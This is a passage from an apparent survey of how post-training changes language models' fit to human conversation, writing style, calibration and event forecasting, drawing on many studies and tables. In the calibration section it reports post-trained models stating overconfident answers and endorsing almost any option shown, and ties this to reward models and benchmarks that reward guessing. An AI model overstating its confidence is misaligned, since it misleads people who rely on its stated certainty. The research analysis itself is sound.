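Kang and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on one of its own eight replies, chosen at random. A model that matched people exactly would have the same perplexity on its own replies as on human ones, because both would come from the same distribution.

Most post-trained models do badly on this test. Qwen2.5-14B has a perplexity of 2.8 on its own Reddit replies and 32.2 on replies people wrote. It writes as if choosing among fewer than three equally likely tokens at each step, and the tokens people write are mostly not among them. Only three of the 30 post-trained results show the opposite pattern: Llama and Mistral on WildChat, and Mistral on LMSYS-Chat.

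Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity, but in 26 of the 30 comparisons the base model's perplexity was higher on its own replies than on human ones (9.0 against 3.6 for Mistral on WildChat). Base models' replies are thus often less predictable than people's, the opposite of the problem with post-trained models. One likely cause is that mistakes accumulate. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting vs. Acting* that base models are very sensitive to a single incoherent token, because they continue the incoherent text. Another possible cause is the averaging. Kang and colleagues sum the loss over all tokens, so a few long, repetitive human messages can lower the human figure.

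Equal perplexity on human replies and on the model's own replies would prove little by itself, because a model that gave every token the same probability would achieve this too and predict nothing. The perplexity on human replies is the stronger evidence, and the perplexity on the model's own replies mainly helps to diagnose what went wrong.

### Memorized text and prompt format

All five corpora were public before developers released the models, and Kang and colleagues do not report checking whether the pretraining data included the conversations. Leakage would help both the base model and its post-trained version, but not necessarily equally. If a base model had memorized some of the wording and post-training had weakened that memory, the measured gap would overstate the general loss in predictive ability.

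Li and colleagues' results make it unlikely that memorization explains the whole gap. They compared Llama 2 with two post-trained versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and compared the open model OLMo with its RLHF version. Some of their nine text corpora consisted of scientific papers and BBC news stories published after the models were built. The post-trained versions had higher perplexity on these texts too, and on collections of chat-assistant data, which resemble what developers use in post-training. However, the newly published texts are articles rather than conversations, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody has yet repeated Kang and colleagues' test on conversations that are certain to be new to the models.

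The prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kang and colleagues gave the post-trained models only the chat version, so their design cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the instructions. In Shapira and colleagues' study of game decisions, matching the prompt formats roughly halved the base model's win ratio. A similar reduction here would still leave a gap for the Qwen and Llama pairs, but might leave almost none for Mistral on MultiWOZ, where the original difference was 4%.

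Li and colleagues have evidence that format alone doesn't explain the loss of predictive ability. They continued training every model, base and post-trained, on the corpus it would be tested on, and the post-trained models still had higher perplexity. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target text did not easily restore the original knowledge, though this doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Post-trained models also did worse on the Shannon game, which ignores probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. No temperature setting could therefore fully repair their predictions.

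Overconfidence is only part of the problem on human text. When a post-trained model continued its own writing, it gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. On text by people, it gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base model did. The narrowing described in the previous section therefore appears mainly in the model's own style of answer. On human text, the post-trained model is about as uncertain as the base model and is more often wrong about what comes next.

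### Comparing whole sets of replies

Perplexity is calculated from the probability the model gives each token of one particular reply. MAUVE, the second main measure Kang and colleagues use, compares a set of model replies with a set of human replies.

MAUVE measures how closely a model's replies match people's. An embedding model first turns every reply into a vector, so that replies with similar content lie close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into groups. Counting the human and model replies in each group gives two histograms, P for people and Q for the model. These are combined into a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The divergence KL(P ‖ R) is large when people often write things that the model rarely produces, and KL(Q ‖ R) is large when the model often writes things that people rarely do. A decreasing exponential converts each divergence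 into a score between 0 and 1. As λ varies, the two scores trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A value near 1 means that the two sets of replies are practically indistinguishable. A model can't score well by repeating one very human reply, because it would miss most of what people write.

The table gives the MAUVE score of the base model, then that of the post-trained model.

| Pair | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
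|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.46, 0.39 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96, 0.41 | 0.96, 0.46 | 0.95, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.53, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97, 0.77 | 0.97, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.09 |
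| Qwen3-14B | 0.96, 0.78 | 0.97, 0.87 | 0.95, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.08 |

Kang and colleagues emphasize that base models score 0.95 to 0.97 on the first three corpora. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.86 and 0.82 on the two sets of chatbot logs. On the two task corpora, no base model scores above 0.71, and on MultiWOZ both Qwen2.5 models score slightly higher after post-training. Base models seem to reproduce the overall pattern of human messages very well when people can talk about anything, but much less well when people are working toward a particular goal.

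The embeddings cover only the replies, not the conversations that led to them, so shuffling a model's replies among the conversations would not change its MAUVE score. The score measures whether the model's overall mixture of messages matches what people write, and a model can score well even if many of its replies don't fit their conversations.

This may be why MAUVE and perplexity rank the post-trained models differently. On WildChat, post-trained Mistral has a much better perplexity on human replies than post-trained Qwen3-14B (4.1 against 6.4, where lower is better) but a much worse MAUVE score (0.62 against 0.87, where higher is better). Perplexity is more relevant for estimating how likely a given message is, and MAUVE for generating a realistic set of messages.

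### What simulated users do

A dialogue act is the function of a turn in a conversation, such as informing, requesting, thanking or saying goodbye. Kang and colleagues used an automatic labeler to assign acts to the users' turns in MultiWOZ. On the original human turns, the labeler agreed exactly with the existing annotations 88.6% of the time. They then compared the frequencies of acts for people and for models using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is 0 when they are identical. They calculated it for single turns and for sequences of two and three turns, in which only the user's target turn came from the model.

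| Pair | Single acts, base | Single acts, post-trained | Three-turn sequences, base | Three-turn sequences, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.198 | 0.265 | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.190 | 0.138 | 0.338 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.331 | 0.389 |

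Post-training brought Qwen2.5-14B closer to people on single acts, cutting the distance between them from 0.175 to 0.119. Kang and colleagues acknowledge Qwen2.5 as an exception, but Qwen3-8B also improved on single acts, so post-training helped in three of the six pairs. On three-turn sequences, which test whether an act fits what came before it, the improvement was almost zero for Qwen2.5-14B and disappeared for Qwen3-8B. These are point estimates from 807 contexts, and a difference of 0.004 is too small to mean much. No model resembled people as closely as two random halves of the human corpus resembled each other.

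One plausible reason for the exception is that a MultiWOZ user only has to state requirements, answer the clerk's questions and ask for a reference number, which a model that follows instructions can do from the list of goals in its prompt. The dialogue-act labels also discard the wording, where the perplexity results show the most damage. Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity on the human turns of the same corpus rose from 5.1 to 20.1.

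In DialOp, the simulated user sees a private list of wishes, and post-trained models follow it too closely. Kang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each wish that a message expressed. Human users expressed 0.9 wishes per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. In one conversation, the assistant opens by asking how the user is doing. The person and the base model both reply that they are fine. The post-trained model says that it is in town for the day, asks for recommendations, and adds that it would like somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating.

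The count somewhat overstates the difference because, as Kang and colleagues point out, post-trained models tend to copy the wording of the list while base models paraphrase it, and the annotating model spots exact copies more easily. But copying from the list also makes a model sound unlike a person, and the opening exchange above involves no subtle paraphrase.

### Variety among eight replies

Kang and colleagues had each model answer each context eight times and used the Vendi score to measure how much its answers varied. The score estimates how many of the answers are effectively distinct in meaning. It is 1 if they all mean the same thing and 8 if they have nothing in common. On Reddit, the base models scored between 6.2 and 6.5 and the post-trained models between 3.3 and 5.1. The score fell after post-training in all 30 comparisons, and most sharply on DialOp, where Qwen3-14B went from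 6.4 to 2.4.

Variety of wording usually fell too, though less consistently. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers share, so a higher value means less variety. On Reddit, it rose after post-training from 0.012 to 0.314 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.015 to 0.079 for Mistral. On WildChat, however, Mistral's self-BLEU fell from 0.090 to 0.060 and its Vendi score fell from 6.0 to 5.5, so its wording became more varied while the range of messages narrowed.

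Kang and colleagues remove exact duplicates before they calculate these scores, so a model that repeats an answer looks more varied than it is. The larger limitation is that each context has only one human reply, so it is unknown how varied eight people's replies would have been. The base models' high perplexity on their own replies suggests that those replies may vary too much. The diversity scores show that post-training makes replies less varied, but only the perplexity and MAUVE results show that this makes them less like human replies.

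To find where post-trained models' answers resemble each other, Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, adjusting the sampling so that base and post-trained models had a similar variety of phrases overall. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt still appeared in about 60% of the post-trained model's answers. These repeated passages, which they call anchor spans, tend to appear in the same order, while the text between them varies. Li and colleagues suggest that this shared structure helps a model write long, coherent answers, because it can predict where its own text is going. If so, a model may lose some predictive accuracy in becoming a good assistant, though their experiments don't show that this trade-off is unavoidable.

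### Grammar and vocabulary

Studies of style can compare model text with human text without using probabilities or embeddings. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the result with the next 500 words of the original on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric, drawn from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber. The texts came from six genres, including news, fiction and podcast transcripts, and every model produced usable output for 8,290 of them.

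The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style. They used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. After instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B used "unease" 63 times as often as people did, and "palpable" 47 times as often. The 8B and 70B models had similar habits, so the larger model did not write more like a person.

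Base models were still distinguishable from people. A simple linear classifier using the 66 features told their text from human text about 75% of the time, and a more flexible one typically did so 93% to 98% of the time. The models also sometimes repeated themselves, as when Llama 3 8B wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in one document. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reviews further evidence, including a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues in which human writers differed from one another more than any of them differed from a language model. A model can therefore match the average rate of a feature while missing the variation between writers, which comparisons of average rates would not reveal.

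Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, followed the base model Llama-7B through instruction tuning and RLHF on two tasks. RLHF improved the quality of the answers but made them longer, more repetitive and easier for software to detect as AI-generated.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. The models replaced one speaker in 707 everyday English conversations, and Eberstadt measured how often a reply reused the grammatical rules of the previous turn, which people do to some extent without noticing. Four of the base models were statistically indistinguishable from the people they replaced, and the other four reused slightly more rules. All eight instruction-tuned models reused more than people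 did, with odds about 1.5 to 2.2 times as high.

Instruction-tuned models overlapped more with their partner's grammar than base models did, but they also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations, because their replies contained more grammatical structure. Once Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, instruction-tuned models were less likely than base models to reuse a given rule, with odds about 0.6 times as high. They do depart from human behavior, but largely because they write fuller replies. In meaning, even the base models stayed closer to the previous turn than people did, and the instruction-tuned models stayed closer still in all eight pairs.

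Milička and colleagues made the broadest comparison of styles, grouping Biber's features into six dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative writing. They measured how far each model's continuation moved from the human one, relative to the normal difference between two halves of a human text. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to people of all the models tested, with a shift comparable to the difference between the two human halves. Its instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style, but changing the system prompt did. GPT-3.5-turbo's style shifted considerably when it received ChatGPT's long default prompt instead of a short request to continue the text, which is another reason to be cautious about comparisons that use only one prompt.

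The advantage of base models did not extend to Czech. Neither Llama 3.1 405B nor davinci-002 produced usable Czech text. The best model in Czech was Claude 3 Opus, which is post-trained, but its average shift was about as large as that of the worst models in English. A base model can only imitate the kinds of writing it has seen a lot of, and the pretraining corpus contains far less text in most languages than in English.

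## Confidence in answers and forecasts of real events

Researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the truth on quiz questions, which have correct answers, and on questions about future events, whose answers eventually become known. A conversation transcript, by contrast, shows only what one person happened to write. Post-training usually helps on these questions by making a model more accurate, but it does not necessarily make the model's probabilities more reliable. A model can answer more questions correctly and still assign its answers higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies.

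### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included calibration plots, which show how often a model is right at each level of confidence. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already found poor calibration in Anthropic's RLHF models, and a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it.

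Adjusting the temperature can calibrate a model more easily than it can make the model match human answers. For calibration, raising the temperature only has to lower the model's confidence to the level of its accuracy, and a wrong order among the unlikely options does little harm. But fitting the temperature requires questions with known answers, and the right setting can differ between models and kinds of question.

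Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, point out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in chat format, so the effect of the training could not be separated from that of the format. To separate them, they tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a set of four-option knowledge questions in 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly. Each post-trained model answered once with the plain prompt given to the base model and once with its chat template.

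| Pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) | Brier, base | Brier, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
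| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

In all six pairs, post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration and the Brier score. The average calibration error rose by 13 points with the plain prompt and by another 3 points with the chat template, so most of the increase came from post-training rather than the template. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model.

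Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. It answers 58% of the questions correctly, and a calibration error of 0.42 is about what a model gets if it gives nearly 100% to its chosen answer every time. Someone who ignored its confidence and assumed a 58% chance for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24, far better than the model's 0.416. (The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but a Brier score that high is possible at this accuracy only if it covers the chosen answer alone.)

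Free-form answers have no option letters whose probabilities could serve as confidence, so Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share of answers in a group as the model's confidence in that answer, and they call calibration by this measure semantic calibration. Base models were well calibrated, but reinforcement learning for instruction following made them less so. The narrowing that Liu measured could explain this, because a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten would be scored as certain.

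### Asking a model how sure it is

Most users never see a model's probabilities and can only ask how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tried three ways of asking. One, a method from Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model a candidate answer, asks whether it is correct and reads the probability of "true". The others ask for a percentage or for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each of the four options in turn, so that a good forecaster would have to express low confidence three times out of four.

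The base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions in all 18 comparisons (six pairs, three methods), with or without the chat template for the post-trained model. For every post-trained model in chat format, stated percentages were also worse calibrated than the "true" probability, although Tian and colleagues (2023) had found the reverse for such models. The results probably differ because the models here were also asked about wrong options. A model that stated 100% confidence in every option would have a calibration error of 0.75, because only one option in four is right. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.71 on stated percentages, so it endorsed almost any answer it was shown.

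Part of this overconfidence comes from the wording of the prompt. In a further test, the candidate answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Post-trained models were more confident in the same answer when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points for the "true" probability, 18 points for percentages and 27 points for phrases. Their average calibration errors were also 0.10 to 0.26 higher. The effect was large for the Gemma and Qwen models but only about two points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence. This may be because the assistant's answers in post-training data are nearly always right, which would teach a model to trust whatever appears in the assistant's turn.

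As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking for its confidence in that answer. This needs no retraining and narrows the gap between base and post-trained models.

Several features of post-training could produce the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in reinforcement learning often favor confident responses whether or not they are correct, and that synthetic training data adds to the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing, and developers who train toward high benchmark scores reward guessing.

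There is little evidence on how well calibrated the strongest models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. Outsiders cannot produce the missing results because the models' base versions are not public.

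### Extrapolating a series of numbers

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared base and post-trained models on forecasting series of numbers instead of yes-or-no events. They tested the base and post-trained ("instruct") versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. This design can show the effects of size and post-training, and whether the two interact.

The main set consists of 100 simulated epidemics. Each infected person infects others at a fixed rate, so daily cases grow faster over time. An intervention between day 70 and day 149 then cuts transmission, and cases eventually decline. The models received the first 60 days of each series and had to continue it for another 210. A control set contained 100 series that grew linearly.

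All four models received the same prompt, which was just the series of numbers separated by spaces, with no instructions or chat template. Each model wrote ten continuations per series at a temperature of 0.8.

Merrill and colleagues scored the continuations with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. The CRPS takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below a threshold, squares its error, and sums the squared errors over all possible thresholds. If all ten continuations give the same number, the CRPS is the distance from that number to the outcome, so a unanimous forecast of 5,000 cases when 200 occur scores 4,800. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

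| Days ahead | Model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, post-trained | Series on which post-training made CRPS at least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70B | 1,300 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 16 | 405B | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| 90 | 70B | 270 | 310 | 27% |
| 90 | 405B | 550 | 9,400 | 51% |
| 210 | 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 210 | 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

At 16 days, most interventions had not yet happened and post-training made little difference. At 210 days, the typical 70B forecast was only slightly worse after post-training, but on 41% of the series the error was at least ten times larger. At 405B, the typical forecast was 34 times worse. The larger base model also did worse than the smaller one, with a median error of 680 against 190, so the larger model was less accurate even before post-training and was also harmed more by it. On MMLU, by contrast, larger models lost less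 calibration.

Post-training had much less effect on the linear series, raising the average error by about 20% at 70B and not at all at 405B. Large errors appear when a trend accelerates and then breaks, because a model that continues the curve soon reaches absurd values. Even with the most extreme 10% of series at each end removed, the post-trained 405B model had an average CRPS of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases a day, in simulated populations of at most one million people. A few explosive forecasts dominate these averages, so the medians better describe a typical series.

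The paper warns against attributing the result to RLHF, because Meta's post-training also included instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on output formats, and Meta did not release the intermediate checkpoints. Merrill and colleagues note that the result might not hold when a model states percentiles instead of continuing a series. It might also not carry over to normal use, because the prompts lacked the chat template that people use with post-trained models. However, the MMLU comparison found post-trained models better calibrated without the template than with it, so omitting it does not necessarily put them at a disadvantage. Merrill and colleagues also cite Gruver and colleagues (2023), who found that the chat versions of Llama 2 forecast a standard collection of time series worse than the base versions.

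The rest of the study covers only post-trained models, but it shows that the choice of score can change which models look better. Merrill and colleagues built a benchmark from a computer strategy game, in which a model reads a report on an invented world and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury many turns later. They ranked 28 models by general capability. On yes-or-no questions about these quantities, scored with the Brier score, more capable models did better (a rank correlation of +0.45). On numerical forecasts of the same quantities, scored with CRPS at the longest horizon, more capable models did worse (−0.42). When the researchers computed Brier scores from the numerical forecasts, the more capable models did better again.

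The Brier score for a yes-or-no question such as "Will the treasury exceed 500?" is at most 1, whether the forecast is too high by a factor of two or a million. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has no such limit and grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985–1989, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them, but then followed the trend to a median about seven million times too high. Such an error would have little effect on the score in a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, so the harm Merrill and colleagues measured in Llama might be much smaller on event questions, or absent.

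### Forecasting events

Published scores on event questions mostly compare post-trained models with each other. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and gave them only the question. The models were four versions of Claude and two instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, all post-trained.

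On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. The larger Qwen model was statistically indistinguishable from that constant forecast, and the smaller one was worse, at 0.234. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

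Tests on past events can leak the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the prompt, when an article in it contains later information, from leakage through the weights, when the outcome was in the training data. Li, Li and Cong chose a June 2025 boundary to exclude leakage through the weights for all four Claude models, but their table gives January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. Some of the events it was asked to forecast may therefore have happened before its training data ended. If so, the leak helped it little, since it scored 0.189.

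None of this shows whether a post-trained model forecasts events better than the base model it came from. This would be easy to test, because a base model can assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" as answers to a question without following any instructions. Neither Li, Li and Cong nor the forecasting groups discussed below tested this in their event studies. In the forecasting groups' papers, "base" again refers to a model that has already been post-trained.

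### Why a reward for forecasts can work

The ordinary stages of post-training damage calibration, but further reinforcement learning can improve it if the reward measures forecast quality. Researchers collect questions about events whose outcomes are already known, hide from the model everything published after a cutoff date, and ask it for the probability p that each event happens. The reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

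Suppose that, given the information in the prompt, the event has a true chance q. The average reward for stating p is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the average reward is highest when p = q. A score with this property is called strictly proper. If we ignore the reasoning text, the formula for the optimum in the section on reward training implies that the trained model states p with probability proportional to π0(p) · exp(−(p − q)²/β). A weaker KL penalty (smaller β) concentrates its forecasts around the true chance q.

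This avoids the conflict between reward and prediction that is present throughout preference training. A forecaster needs to give only one response, a number that already expresses the uncertainty, so the model can give the same forecast every time and still be perfectly calibrated.

A preference reward lacks this property. Raters who judge a forecast before the event can respond to its tone, its detail or its agreement with their own view, and the reward they give does not depend on q. Training on their approval would improve the forecasts only if the raters happened to prefer accurate ones.

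### The pull toward 0% and 100%

The benefits of a proper score depend on the size of the rewards, and some training methods discard that information. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a model can forecast 5% or 10%. If the event does not happen, the 5% forecast scores 0.0075 higher. If it happens, the 10% forecast scores 0.0925 higher. On average, the 10% forecast scores 0.0025 higher. But the 5% forecast is nearer to the outcome nine times out of ten, so a method that only records which forecast was nearer will favor 5% over 10% and, for the same reason, 1% over 5%.

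Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used a method of this kind in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. Two post-trained models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each wrote two forecasts for each of about 9,400 Polymarket questions. The researchers marked the forecast nearer to the outcome as preferred and trained on the pairs with DPO. With β = 0.1, as they set it, the DPO optimum would multiply the model's starting odds of forecasting 5% rather than 10% in the example by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. No real run comes close to this optimum, but the training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

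The forecasts still improved on 2,300 later questions. The Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1. Training on randomly ordered pairs produced 0.214 and 0.212, respectively, so most of the gain came from the outcomes. As expected from the argument above, the forecasts also became more extreme. The share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, while the share more than about 71 points off rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The gains from close forecasts outweighed the losses from large misses on average, but they might not for someone who stakes a great deal on a single forecast.

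The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning with a proper score. GRPO samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Because this division rescales rewards separately for each question, a large loss when an unlikely event happens counts no more than the small gain from forecasting closer to zero when it doesn't. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used GRPO with a Brier reward and found that 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event, one model described the chance as "almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000.

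When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some of the model's outputs mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. The researchers then added penalties for such text and trained on about 110,000 questions, most machine-generated. After this training, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

Even the exact Brier score does little to discourage a forecast of zero. For an event with a 1% chance, forecasting 0% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0001, but makes the expected log loss infinite. Using the log score as the reward would therefore discourage such forecasts more strongly, but its unbounded penalties make training noisier. Mantic, a forecasting company, found training more stable with the Brier score.

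### Results of training on outcomes

After these changes, Turtel and colleagues tested their forecasters on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with prediction dates after the last training question had resolved. The models were given news headlines from before the prediction date, and the researchers used another model to remove questions whose headlines revealed the outcome. The starting model was the same 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which already had instruction and reasoning training.

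| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After outcome training, GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| After outcome training, ReMax (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A model trained with it became more accurate and better calibrated than o1, a much larger reasoning model of the time. Training closed about 40% of the starting model's distance to the market price.

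In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) replaced the Brier reward with the log score and limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to cap the penalty for any one miss. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 program-generated questions based on news articles. On 293 separate human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model lowered its Brier score only to 0.239, and Qwen3-235B, with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211.

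Before this training, Qwen3-32B's average log loss on the Metaculus questions was 0.721, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The gain may therefore come partly from undoing overconfidence that earlier post-training had introduced. Testing that would require the base model's forecasts.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by Mantic, describes similar training for a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In Mantic's system, research agents first collect evidence. The forecasting model reads their summary and describes a probability distribution over when the event will happen. The system then uses this distribution to calculate the chance that the event happens by the deadline. Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and without dividing by the standard deviation.

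Training raised the model's average score on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models that Mantic tested in the same system. The Metaculus scale is a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight, so the gain corresponds to a fall in log loss from about 0.43 to 0.38 nats. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions in the previous tournament had resolved "yes", would have scored 22.3. Without the research and the distribution tool, training added 3 points instead of 7. The post includes no Brier scores or calibration errors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from calibration and how much from better discrimination between likely and unlikely events.

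Mantic and the earlier studies collected the evidence before training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search during training, so the reward also shaped how it gathered evidence. Their model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and look up financial series before submitting a probability. Filters removed prediction-market sites, pages dated after the cutoff, and anything that another model judged would reveal the outcome. After one pass through 2,113 questions, calibration error had fallen from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model answered nearly every question, up from 79%. Search attempts per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

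The paper emphasizes that its trained model did better than every leading commercial model tested. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same environment. That difference is too small to rank the two models, and always answering 50% would have beaten both with a score of 0.250. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189. Training clearly improved the model's calibration and its willingness to answer, but these scores give little evidence that it could tell which events would happen.

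### Forecasters against crowds and professionals

Prediction markets outperformed the models in both studies that report a market price. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the price, scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. A comparison of forecasters therefore depends heavily on whether they could see the crowd's estimate, and is hard to interpret if it doesn't report this.

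The best systems compete publicly on Metaculus. They are typically commercial post-trained models inside a program that organizes the research. Mantic says its entry in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup beat the community's combined forecast and most professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, the most recent one completed, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the spring's top ten human forecasters were in the top ten again, and Preseen's system had fallen from third to 40th.

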